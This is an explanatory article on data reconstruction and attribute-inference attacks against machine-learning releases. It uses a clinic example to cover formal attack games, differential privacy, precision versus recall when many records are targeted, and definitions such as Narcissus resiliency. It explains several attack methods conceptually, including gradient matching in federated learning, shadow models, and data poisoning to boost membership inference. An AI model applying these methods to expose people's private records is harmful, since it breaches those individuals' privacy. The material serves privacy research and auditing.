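# Data reconstruction attacks on machine-learning training sets: inferring many records rather than one

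## Training records, hidden attributes and the ways a model reveals them

A data reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover private records from something computed from them, which may be a trained machine-learning model, a set of published statistics, or an artificial table that imitates the real one. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper), describe the usual task as completing a partial record. The attacker can get age, sex and postcode from voter rolls or social media, and wants the fields that those sources don't provide, such as income, disease status or household wealth.

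In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough counting questions about a database can rebuild almost all of it. Attacks on trained machine-learning models followed about a decade later. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces one large family of these attacks to work on a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker who knew a patient's predicted dose and some background facts could infer the patient's genetic markers.

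### A table of patients and a classifier

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will return to hospital within a year. It assembles a table with one row, or record, for each of 1,000 past patients. Four invented rows look like this:

| Patient | Age | Postcode | Daily medicines | Diabetes | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 71 | 4051 | 6 | yes | yes |
| Ben | 68 | 4051 | 5 | yes | yes |
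| Carla | 29 | 4055 | 0 | no | no |
| Dev | 24 | 4055 | 0 | yes | yes |

The clinic deletes the names first, but this protects the patients less than one might expect. Age and postcode are quasi-identifiers, meaning that neither identifies a person alone but the two together may, and outsiders can look them up. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes the standard demonstration. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for 20 dollars and looked for the governor, William Weld. Six people in Cambridge had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode.

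We assume the attacker knows every entry in Dev's row except the one for diabetes. The entries the attacker has are Dev's known attributes, and the missing one is the sensitive attribute.

Training a classifier on the table means adjusting the model's weights, a long list of numbers, until the model's output for each row comes close to that row's label, here "readmitted" or "not readmitted". The clinic can then make predictions without the table. Given a new patient's details, the model computes a confidence score for each label and predicts the label with the higher score. The clinic doesn't want to disclose who has diabetes, but diabetes is one of the inputs, and a model must learn the associations in its training data to predict well. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) finds that the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the model's output is a significant factor in attackers'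 success.

### What an organisation may release

At a minimum, the clinic returns a predicted label, "readmitted" or "not readmitted", for each record a user submits. A user can submit Dev's record twice, with diabetes set to "yes" and then to "no", to see whether the label changes. Many services also return confidence scores, which reveal differences too small to change the label. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes an attack that uses these differences. The model was trained on Dev's record with the true value in it, so a query containing that value is more likely to get a correct prediction and a high score. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, call both arrangements black-box access, meaning that the attacker can query the model but cannot look inside it.

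If the clinic hands over the weights, for instance by installing the model on customers' own devices, the attacker has white-box access. The attacker can then see every internal value between input and output, and no one can limit how many queries they run.

In federated learning, several clinics can train one model together without pooling their records. Each clinic uses its own records to compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight, and sends it off. A gradient computed from only a few records can expose them almost whole. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy-enhancing technologies, describes an attack that starts from random dummy records. The attacker computes the gradient the dummies would produce and keeps altering them until their gradient matches the real one. The dummies then look like the original data.

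Some releases, such as published counts and synthetic tables, involve no classifier. A published count exposes a total over many people, but combining two counts can reveal something about one person. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give an example in which one query counts the people in a medical database who have the sickle cell trait, and another counts those with the trait who are not named X. Both counts cover large groups, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait. A synthetic table consists of artificial rows from a generator fitted to the real ones. It exposes the relations between columns, which it must preserve to be useful, and sometimes near-copies of real rows.

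### Pattern and memorisation

A correct guess about Dev's diabetes may come from a general pattern that the release exposes, or from something in the release that is specific to Dev. Much of the argument about how serious these attacks are depends on distinguishing these two sources.

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates the general pattern with a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. As a result, Mary, a smoker, has to pay more for insurance, whether or not she took part in the study. At the clinic, the pattern might be that most readmitted patients over 65 who take five or more medicines have diabetes. An attacker who learns this from the model will guess correctly that Ana has diabetes, and would do just as well on a similar person whom the clinic had never treated.

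In the other case, memorisation, the model retains information specific to one training record, beyond the general pattern of the data. Dev is 24, takes no medicines and has diabetes, so the general pattern gives the wrong answer. Suppose the attacker submits Dev's record twice, and the model predicts a 0.05 chance of readmission with diabetes set to "no" and 0.90 with "yes". Dev was readmitted, so the attacker chooses "yes". If a model trained on only the other 999 patients would have returned 0.05 and 0.08, then nearly all of the difference between the two predictions came from training on Dev's record.

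Retraining without each patient in turn is expensive, but an auditor can get at the same difference by comparing groups. Golob and colleagues ran identical attacks on people in the training set and on people from the same population who were not in it. The data were 1,000 rows of a standard census table, and the hidden field was income, recorded as one of two values. Their score gives extra weight to rare values, so that always guessing the commoner value earns 50 out of 100. Averages over three attacks came out as follows:

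| Method that produced the released table | Score on training records | Score on outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop (statistical generator) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Cell suppression (blanks out risky entries in the real table) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |

All three releases are about equally informative about outsiders. An evaluation based only on training records would rank TabDDPM somewhat worse than Synthpop, but it would not show why. Nearly everything an attacker learns from the Synthpop table comes from general patterns, while the TabDDPM table also reveals information specific to the people in the training data. Golob and colleagues found that TabDDPM's risk fell mainly on atypical, demographically rare records like Dev's.

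Memorisation can occur even when a model is trained carefully. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US standards institute NIST, cites Vitaly Feldman's result that a model has to memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases. Roughly, this is because when data contain many rare kinds of case, the model may have only one example of a kind to learn from.

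Researchers disagree about whether the pattern alone can harm privacy. Dwork and Roth argue that a study of smoking leaks nothing about the smoker, since its effect on the smoker is the same with or without the smoker's data. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, answer that this is fair only if the attacker already knew the population well. An attacker who learned the pattern from the model could not have made the guess without the model. I think the two positions are compatible only because they concern different decisions. The clinic's choice to release the model made a difference to Ana, even though Ana's choice to contribute a record did not.

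### Four kinds of attack

In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. Membership can itself be sensitive. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that if every patient in a training set has a certain disease, learning that a neighbour is in the set reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer doubts that this happens often, because few training sets cover a whole population, so a record that matches the neighbour's age and postcode may belong to somebody else.

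In attribute inference, the attacker predicts a sensitive attribute of a training record from its known attributes and some access to the model or release. The attacker can do this by running a membership test for each possible value of the attribute. To infer whether Dev has diabetes, for example, the attacker tests whether the training set contained Dev's record with diabetes marked "yes", then tests the version marked "no".

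An attacker who uses property inference learns a statistic about the training set, such as the share of patients with diabetes, but nothing about any one person. Domingo-Ferrer notes an exception in federated learning, where one participant's training set may be the health readings from a single owner's phone, so the statistic describes that person.

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a model, usually a generative one, to output examples from its training data, such as a passage of text or a photograph.

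### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about the procedure that turns records into a release. In words: whatever the procedure puts out, it would have been nearly as likely to put out the same thing if any one person's record had been missing. Dwork makes "nearly" exact. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by the presence of one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

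$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The bound holds in both directions because *D* and *D′* are interchangeable. The data holder chooses ε, and a smaller value makes the bound stricter. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any output by up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that NIST replaced with a final version in 2025, reports a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Values used in practice are higher. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which allows a factor of more than 300 million. A bound that weak gives little assurance by itself, so auditors have to measure the leakage by attacking the release.

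The procedure has to be random. Suppose the exact count of people with the sickle cell trait is 41 with Mr X in the database and 40 without him. A procedure that always returns the exact count outputs 41 with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no finite ε can bound the ratio of those probabilities. Data holders therefore add random noise to the counts or, when they train a model, to the gradients.

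Suppose an attacker knows every record except Dev's and thinks there is an even chance that Dev is in the table. With ε = ln 2, about 0.69, each output is at most twice as likely in one case as in the other, so the release cannot raise the attacker's confidence above two in three. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows that Dev is in the table and wants a value in Dev's row. Changing that value amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the factor of two applies twice and the ceiling rises to four in five. Some authors define DP by replacing a record instead, and *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) notes that ε differs by a factor of two between the conventions. Anyone comparing two published values of ε has to check which convention each author used.

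Differential privacy (DP) is designed to limit memorisation while still allowing a model to learn general patterns. In an example from Near and Darais, if differentially private statistics show that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can infer that a particular Joe probably does too, even if he never contributed data.

### One record or many

The guarantee covers one record at a time, and most researchers score attacks in the same way. Golob and colleagues, for instance, exclude attacks that exploit several target records jointly from their scope. An attacker, however, can use many records together. Someone who holds the clinic's model and the known attributes of all 1,000 patients can name only the thirty for whom the model's response is unmistakable. A method that is right 60 per cent of the time overall might be right almost every time on those thirty. The attacker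 can also use one record to infer another. If a published count shows that exactly one of Carla and Dev has diabetes, finding out whether Carla has it also reveals whether Dev does.

Testing many records can also work against the attacker, because false positives add up. A membership test that wrongly flags one non-member in a hundred gives fairly good evidence about one person. Run over a million candidate records, it flags about 10,000 that were never in the training set, which may far outnumber the real members it finds. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a test with few enough of these errors does yield many training records at once, in a setting where the attacker designs the data distribution. For an attacker who wants many records, the question is therefore when an attack that looks weak on average becomes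 dangerous, and when one that looks strong against a single target fails to scale.

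## Inferring one record, a set of records or the whole training set

How dangerous an attack looks depends on what the attacker has to output and how that output is scored. Salem and colleagues specify both by writing each attack as a game, a format borrowed from cryptography. A challenger, representing the clinic, draws the data, trains the model and gives the attacker some information. The attacker outputs a guess, and a rule fixed beforehand determines whether the attacker wins.

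### Games about a single record

The attribute inference game runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set $S$ of $n$ records from a population distribution $\mathcal{D}$.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the target record $z$ is a random member of $S$. On tails, $z$ is a fresh draw from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The challenger runs the training algorithm $\mathcal{T}$ on $S$ to get a model, $\theta$.
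4. The attacker receives $\mathcal{T}$, $\mathcal{D}$, $n$, $\theta$ and $\varphi(z)$, the part of the target record that the attacker is assumed to know.
5. The attacker outputs a guess $\tilde a$ and wins if it equals $\pi(z)$, the sensitive attribute.

If the target is Dev, $\varphi(z)$ consists of age, postcode, medicines and readmission, and $\pi(z)$ is the diabetes entry. The coin lets the scorer compare success on training records with success on records outside the training set, as Golob and colleagues did for their released tables. An attacker with only black-box access gets an oracle instead of $\theta$, which returns the model's output for any record the attacker submits.

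A raw success rate means little without knowing how well the attacker would have done with no model at all. Salem and colleagues therefore prefer the attacker's advantage,

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\frac{p-G}{1-G},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct guess and $G$ is the probability of guessing correctly from prior knowledge alone. If half of all patients have diabetes, an attacker who is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.2. If only one patient in ten has it, always answering "no" is right 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker needs 92 per cent to reach the same 0.2.

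In the game for reconstructing one record, the attacker has to produce all of $z$. The game comes from Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, and the attacker in it is an informed adversary, who already knows every other training record. Two symbols change meaning. $S$ now stands for the $n-1$ records that the attacker knows, and $\pi$ for a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the attacker believes about the missing record before seeing the model. The challenger draws $z$ from $\pi$ and trains the model on $S$ and $z$ together. The attacker then outputs a candidate $\tilde z$, and a loss function $\ell(z,\tilde z)$ measures how far the candidate is from the truth. Training is $(\eta,\gamma)$-reconstruction robust if, for every dataset $S$ and every attacker,

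$$\Pr[\ell(z,\tilde z)\le\eta]\le\gamma.$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest error that still counts as a successful reconstruction, and $\gamma$ is a ceiling on the attacker's chance of success. With $\eta=0$ and $\gamma=0.05$, for example, no attacker recovers the record exactly more than one time in twenty. (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use $\gamma$ for the error threshold instead, so the letters need checking from paper to paper.)

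The choice of loss $\ell$ affects which reconstructions count as breaches. A loss that averages over all pixels would miss the breach if a reconstructed photograph of a car had the wrong background but the right licence plate. Balle and colleagues call the choice of loss and threshold a policy question, which depends on how much leakage would seriously harm the person concerned.

Nor can $\gamma$ be as small as one likes. An attacker can always ignore the model and output whichever candidate is most likely to fall within $\eta$ of the truth, which succeeds with probability

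$$\sup_{\tilde z}\Pr_{z\sim\pi}[\ell(z,\tilde z)\le\eta].$$

If the attacker knows everything about Dev except Dev's diabetes status, and thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely, this baseline is 0.5. No training procedure, even one that discards the data, can then be robust with a $\gamma$ below 0.5. Inferring Dev's status is an example of attribute inference, which is reconstruction when the attacker's prior already determines most of the record. Kulynych and colleagues define it this way and use the probability of the most common value as the baseline.

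### Untargeted reconstruction

Some attackers don't target a particular person. In the untargeted game, the challenger draws $S$ and trains $\theta$ as before, but the attacker gets only the oracle and no target. The attacker outputs a set $\tilde S$ of records that supposedly come from the training data. Salem and colleagues wrote this game to describe an attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on large language models.

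They score it by the share of $\tilde S$ that really is in $S$, and call this share recall. Under the usual definitions it is precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\tilde S\cap S|}{|\tilde S|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|\tilde S\cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Precision and recall can differ greatly. Suppose a model was trained on a million passages of text, and an attacker outputs 100 passages, 90 of which are in the training set. Precision is 90 per cent, while recall is 0.009 per cent. The attack may have exposed 90 people, even though it recovered almost none of the training set.

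Salem and colleagues also describe a targeted version for audits. The auditor plants an invented sentence in the training data, such as "the PIN is" followed by four random digits, and measures how much easier the digits are to guess with the model than without it. Because the digits are random, the auditor knows exactly how hard they are to guess without the model, but the score applies to a planted record rather than a real person's.

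### Three goals that involve many records

In the single-target games, the attacker must give an answer for the one target in play. Salem and colleagues distinguish three ways of choosing targets. Targets that the challenger draws at random give the average risk, targets fixed in advance give one person's risk, and targets that the attacker picks give the worst case. An attacker with a whole list of people can also decline to answer for most of them.

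Suppose the attacker knows some attributes of $m$ people who are all in the training set. One goal is to infer the hidden value for each person. Success is measured by comparing the share of correct answers with the imputation baseline, which is the share a guesser could get right from population statistics. Precision and recall are equal because the attacker gives one answer per person.

Golob and colleagues attack every training record in this way, but each attack uses one person's known attributes, so the score for the list is an average over separate single-record attacks. Their scoring gives more weight to rare values. If 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, a correct "yes" scores 1,000/100 = 10 points and a correct "no" scores 1,000/900, or about 1.1. The weighting does not distinguish a confident inference from a lucky guess.

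Another goal is to choose a subset of the list and answer only for the people in it. The measures of success are then precision, the share of the answers that are right, and recall, the number of right answers divided by $m$. Evaluations need both because an attacker can get high precision by answering only for one obvious case, and can raise recall by guessing for everyone.

The attacker also has to choose the subset without looking at the true values. Anyone who has those values can find 600 people for whom a mediocre attack happened to be right. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, point out that in well-known attacks the vulnerable people emerged only from information that the attack itself produced. When Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov tried to re-identify 50 Netflix users in supposedly anonymous data, they had very high confidence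 in 2 of them. An attack on students in edX online courses produced 3 high-confidence matches among 135 targets.

The remaining goal is to recover the whole table without starting from a list. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, uses this difference to define reconstruction as an attack that tries to retrieve whole records and needs no prior knowledge of a targeted person. The scorer has to decide which output row corresponds to which real row, and how many rows the attacker may submit. The number must be limited because an attacker who submitted every possible combination of values would include the entire training set without learning anything.

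Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, deal with this by requiring the output to be the same size as the training set. The attacker may generate extra candidates and discard some, but may not use the real data to choose which to keep. Wen and colleagues match each output to the nearest real record, then report the average distance between the pairs and the coverage, which is the share of real records that are the nearest match for at least one output. An attacker who submits 1,000 copies of Ana's row has an average distance of zero and coverage of 0.1 per cent.

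Wen and colleagues' experiments on photographs of faces show why both pixel error and coverage are necessary. The DeepDream attack adjusts an image until the classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. When they increased the training set from 1,000 photographs to 20,000, DeepDream's average pixel error fell from 0.128 to 0.041, but its coverage also fell, from 100 per cent to under 8 per cent. A larger training set contains more photographs that any given output might resemble, so the error may have fallen without the attack improving. None of the ten attacks they tested recovered a training set exactly.

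### A weak attack that exposes 49 people

In two hypothetical attacks, an attacker tries to infer a yes/no attribute that half of 1,000 people have. In attack X, the attacker guesses for everyone and is right 60 per cent of the time, but can't tell which guesses are correct. In attack Y, the attacker singles out 50 people, guesses correctly for 49 of them, and guesses at random for the other 950.

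| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for all 1,000 people | 600 | about 524 |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 | 60% | about 52% |
| People for whom the attacker has strong evidence | 0 | 50 |
| Precision on those people | none to score | 98% |

Y's total is the 49 correct answers plus about 475 lucky guesses. Someone who will act only on 95 per cent certainty, to deny insurance or to threaten exposure, can use Y's output against 50 people but can't use X's at all. Average accuracy hides this difference, because it makes Y look barely better than chance and X look clearly worse for privacy. If Y's attacker makes no guess about the other 950 people, precision is 98 per cent and recall is 4.9 per cent, and these measure the danger far better than Y's average accuracy of 52 per cent.

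Luck is not a plausible explanation for either attack's results. Coin flips would get at least 49 of 50 answers right about once in 22 trillion attempts, as Y did, and at least 600 of 1,000 right roughly once in seven billion attempts, as X did. X extracts real information, but too little about each record to support a confident claim about any one person. It could still be the more useful attack for an advertiser who sends a thousand leaflets and can accept that four hundred will be wasted.

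Y's 98 per cent precision is evidence of a breach because the attribute is split 50/50. Francis and Wagner describe an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with the same precision, but in their example 98 per cent of construction workers are men, so the attacker has learned nothing about any individual. High precision on a chosen subset is therefore evidence of a breach only if it exceeds the baseline for that same subset.

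Average accuracy can also be misleading in membership inference. Salem and colleagues note that an attack can be right about half the time across a population, which is no better than chance, and still beat chance on particular people or groups. They cite Carlini and colleagues' proposal to count an attack as successful if it is reliable on even a few cases.

### Typical members, statistics and a muddle of names

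An attacker can learn a great deal from a model without achieving any of these goals. In the property inference game, the challenger trains a model on data from one of two versions of the population, say one in which 30 per cent of patients have diabetes and one in which 50 per cent do, and the attacker guesses which. A correct guess reveals the rate of diabetes but not which patients have it. Salem and colleagues prove that resistance to membership inference and resistance to property inference are independent, so a model can have either without the other.

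Model inversion, in one common sense of the term, produces a typical member of a class. For example, an attacker adjusts an input until the clinic's model is as confident as possible in the label "readmitted". The result might describe a 79-year-old who takes nine medicines, even if no such patient exists. Vassilev and colleagues say this method yields images similar in meaning to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct them. The result can still be harmful when the class is a person. If each label in a face-recognition model is a person's name, a typical member of the class is a picture of that person, as Balle and colleagues observe.

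"Model inversion" has other senses too. According to Salem and colleagues, the first formal treatment of attribute inference used that name. But they reserve the term for a game in which the target always comes from the general population, so success measures what the model reveals about people whether or not they were in the training set.

The other terms are used no more consistently. NIST's glossary takes its definition of *attribute inference attacks* from the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and refers to the sensitive attributes of "a training data record", in the singular. The taxonomy discusses attribute inference under data reconstruction, which it defines as recovering an individual's data. Wen and colleagues, in the same year, call reconstruction a "dataset-level attack" that aims to recover the entire training set. Golob and colleagues, in 2026, use "reconstruction" and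 "attribute inference" interchangeably because they consider predicting one hidden field and predicting all of them to be the same problem.

Other surveys divide the field differently. The 2025 survey of privacy-enhancing technologies classes attribute inference as a type of membership inference and treats model inversion and data reconstruction as the same attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) separates the last two because model inversion produces generic representations of a class, while data reconstruction produces specific training examples. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes attribute inference as partial inversion, but says that an inferred attribute should be scored by accuracy compared with class frequencies, and a reconstructed image by a measure of similarity.

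The choice of definition matters because the definitions disagree on which attacks succeed. Wen and colleagues state that a reconstruction attack is not successful if it recovers only a few samples accurately, so Y fails by their standard. Under the NIST definition of attribute inference, Y has succeeded 49 times. A company that announces its model "resists reconstruction" may therefore mean only that nobody can rebuild the whole training set, which can be true even if all 49 people have had a secret exposed. The goals of filling in a list and of answering for a chosen subset have no settled name, but "multi-record inference" describes both.

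### When a correct output is not a reconstruction

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, suspect that no single definition of reconstruction can cover every case. They ask instead what would guarantee that a system is safe from reconstruction, and what would prove that an attack has worked.

Their notation covers all the goals above. A procedure $M$ turns a dataset $S$ into a release $y$, the attacker turns $y$ into an output $z$, and a relation $R(S,z)$ equals 1 when $z$ counts as a valid reconstruction of $S$. A valid reconstruction could be one photograph close to a real one, or fifty correct diagnoses, depending on how $R$ is defined.

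Earlier definitions, including the one by Balle and colleagues, compare the attacker with the best fixed guess that anyone could make without seeing the release. Cohen and colleagues give an example where this comparison fails. Each entry in an image dataset is the *Mona Lisa* with probability one half and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. A dataset of reasonable size almost certainly contains the *Mona Lisa*, so the fixed guess "Mona Lisa" is right with probability close to 1. An attacker can barely beat that baseline, so the system counts as safe under these definitions even if the attacker recovers private photographs of citizens.

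Ignoring outputs that would probably be valid for a fresh dataset anyway does not fix the problem, because no choice of thresholds works for both of the examples below. Suppose we call an output trivial if its chance of matching a fresh dataset exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and require that attackers produce valid, non-trivial outputs with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If half of all datasets contain the *Mona Lisa*, then $\tau$ must be below one half, or else naming the painting counts as an attack. Now suppose the dataset is a string of random bits and the attacker has to name one position and its value. Every possible answer matches a fresh dataset with probability one half. If $\tau$ is below one half, all answers are trivial, and even a system that publishes the entire string passes. If $\tau$ is at least one half, $\varepsilon$ must be too, because blind guessing succeeds half the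 time.

Cohen and colleagues' own definition, Narcissus resiliency, uses the attacker as the baseline. Draw two independent datasets $S$ and $T$ from the same distribution, compute the release from $S$ alone, and let the attacker produce $z$ from it. The procedure is resilient if, for every attacker,

$$\Pr[R(S,z)=1]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(T,z)=1]+\delta.$$

The scorer checks the same output $z$ on both sides, on the left against the real data $S$ and on the right against data $T$ that had no influence on the release. The attacker may do better on the real data by a factor set by $\varepsilon$ plus a small added probability $\delta$. To break the condition, an attacker has to find outputs that fit $S$ but not $T$.

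Suppose an attacker at the clinic always outputs a row for a 70-year-old diabetic who takes five medicines and was readmitted, and 99 per cent of all tables of 1,000 patients contain such a row. The attacker is right 99 per cent of the time on both the real table and a fresh one, so the condition holds, as it should. Suppose another attacker reads unusual rows out of the model, and these are in the real table 80 per cent of the time and in a fresh table 0.1 per cent of the time. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.013, far below 0.80, so the condition fails.

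An attacker who mixes the two strategies, flipping a coin between the common row and an unusual one, has success rates of about 0.90 on the real table and 0.50 on a fresh one. The second rate multiplied by $e$ exceeds 1, so this attacker does not break the condition, even though about 40 per cent of the outputs are serious breaches. The clinic's procedure still fails the definition, because the definition covers every attacker, including the one who leaves out the common rows. But an auditor who has run only the mixed attack and compares its two overall success rates could wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Auditors therefore have to remove common records from the output before computing the score.

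The definition also covers a subset chosen by the attacker. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the dataset is a string of random bits and the attacker names $k$ positions and their values. To break the condition, the attacker must get all $k$ right with probability noticeably above $2^{-k}$. A looser relation, "name 50 people and be right about at least 49", separates X from Y. If X's attacker picks any 50 of the 1,000 answers, and each is independently right with probability 0.6, the chance of success is about 3 in 10 billion, which falls within any realistic $\delta$. Y's attacker succeeds routinely. If the relation were "be right about at least 600 of the 1,000", X's attacker would break the condition instead. Narcissus resiliency thus removes the need to choose a baseline, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm and write it into $R$.

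### Proving that one attack worked

Narcissus resiliency concerns a procedure and a distribution of datasets, but a real attacker faces one model, trained once on one dataset. To cover this case, Cohen and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. They count a record as extracted from a model if a program that reads the model can output the record and is much shorter than any program that could output it without the model. Requiring only a short program would not be enough, since "print 34 a thousand times" is short and outputs a 2,000-digit record without the model.

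This criterion rules out the clinic's common row, which takes only a few characters to write out, but not the *Mona Lisa*. Without the model, a program that prints a digital copy of the painting must be long, so a short program that extracts the copy from an image model shows that the model contains it, even though the extraction harms nobody's privacy.

A single diagnosis cannot pass the test, because any program is longer than the one bit it would recover, but a large set of records can. A column of a million yes/no entries, each equally likely to be either, takes about 125 kilobytes to store. If a program of a few kilobytes could produce that column from the model and a list of known attributes, chance and clever coding would be poor explanations. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly in practice, so Cohen and colleagues suggest running standard compression software on the record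 as a rough check.

Some of the same researchers later argued that Narcissus resiliency leaves out what the attacker knew beforehand (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025, *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*). In their example, each row of a table consists of random yes/no entries, and the release shows only whether each entry differs from the next one in its row. An attacker with no other information still has only even odds of guessing any given entry. An attacker who starts with a long list of candidate rows can check which ones fit the release. With 1,000 rows of 60 entries, a row from outside the table would fit by chance less than once in a million times, so this attacker identifies the entire table. It is hard to say whether they reconstructed the table from the release or already had it on their list.

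Kaplan and colleagues respond by treating the population as unknown. They draw a distribution at random from a wider family, draw both $S$ and $T$ from that distribution, and tell the attacker only the family. The attacker then gets no credit for facts known before the release. They stress that the guarantee covers the recovery of large parts of a row or a dataset and is not a definition of privacy. Their own example shows a disclosure that the guarantee allows. Suppose one of the published pairs consists of high blood pressure and diabetes. An attacker who knows which row is Dev's, and that Dev has high blood pressure, can use that pair to determine with certainty whether Dev has diabetes.

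## What the attacker knows and can do

In Kaplan and colleagues' example, an attacker with a list of candidate rows identified a whole table, while an attacker without the list could only guess. Attacks on trained models depend just as heavily on what the attacker starts with. Researchers assume the attacker has some combination of six things: access to the release, known attributes, knowledge of who is in the training set, knowledge of the population, knowledge of other training records, and influence over the training data.

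### What the attacker can see and look up

Access to the release helps an attacker reconstruct one record or many, but white-box access matters most for many, because the clinic can cap the number of queries but not the use of its weights. Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker with only black-box access can sometimes use "model stealing" to build a working copy of the model from its answers. They also describe grey-box access, where the attacker knows, for example, which public model the clinic started from. Of the ten reconstruction attacks that Wen and colleagues compared, eight need white-box access, including Deep-Leakage, the gradient-matching attack on federated learning. The other two need only queries and sample data that resembles the training set.

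Known attributes also help with both, but the attacker needs them for every target. Someone who wants 1,000 diagnoses this way needs background facts on 1,000 people. In Golob and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the attacker has the artificial table and the target's known attributes, but nobody else's real record. Other attackers can do without known attributes. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024) describes an attack on random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. The attacker can solve for the whole table using only the forest, or fill in the columns they know and solve for the rest.

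Knowledge of who is in the training set is often easy to come by for one person. Sweeney knew that the governor of Massachusetts was a state employee, so his record had to be among those of state employees. For a long list of people, this knowledge is worth more, because without it the attacker has to run a membership test on everyone and false positives add up. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for the share of flagged people who really are members:

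$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot \mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of members among the people tested, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of members that the test flags, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose a test flags 7 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of non-members. If one in ten of the people tested is a member, 89 per cent of those flagged are members. If only one in a hundred is a member, the figure drops to 41 per cent. An attacker who already has the clinic's patient list does not have this problem.

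Knowledge of the population helps the attacker infer one record or many. The attacker mainly uses it to train shadow models, which imitate the target model on data the attacker controls, and to study how such a model treats records that were or weren't in its training data. The attacker can reuse one batch of shadow models for many target records. Knowledge of the population also raises the imputation baseline, so an attacker who knows the population very well has less to gain from the model.

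### Power over the training data

An attacker who can add records to the training set can make a chosen person's record easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) explains this form of data poisoning with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar training records and predicts the most common outcome among them.

Suppose the clinic's model predicts from the three most similar patients. To test whether the table contains Dev's record with diabetes marked "yes", the attacker adds two copies of that record, one labeled "readmitted" and one labeled "not readmitted". They also add a record that differs very slightly, labeled "not readmitted", and then query the model once with Dev's record. If Dev's real record is in the table, the three closest matches are the three exact copies, and "readmitted" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the near-copy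 is the third match and "not readmitted" wins.

Poisoning has a less clean effect on neural networks, but still a large one. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without poisoning, their membership test detected 7 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With eight poisoned images aimed at a target, it detected 59 per cent. If one candidate in ten is a member, precision rises from 89 to 98 per cent. In a census table, targeted poisoning multiplied the true-positive rate for inferring a person's sex by 30.

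This kind of poisoning helps mainly with one record, because each target needs its own poison. Poisoning that helps with many records requires control of a much larger share of the data. Tramèr and colleagues also considered an attacker who supplies half the training set, as one of two hospitals training a model together might. Poisoning on that scale cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight across all the other party's records.

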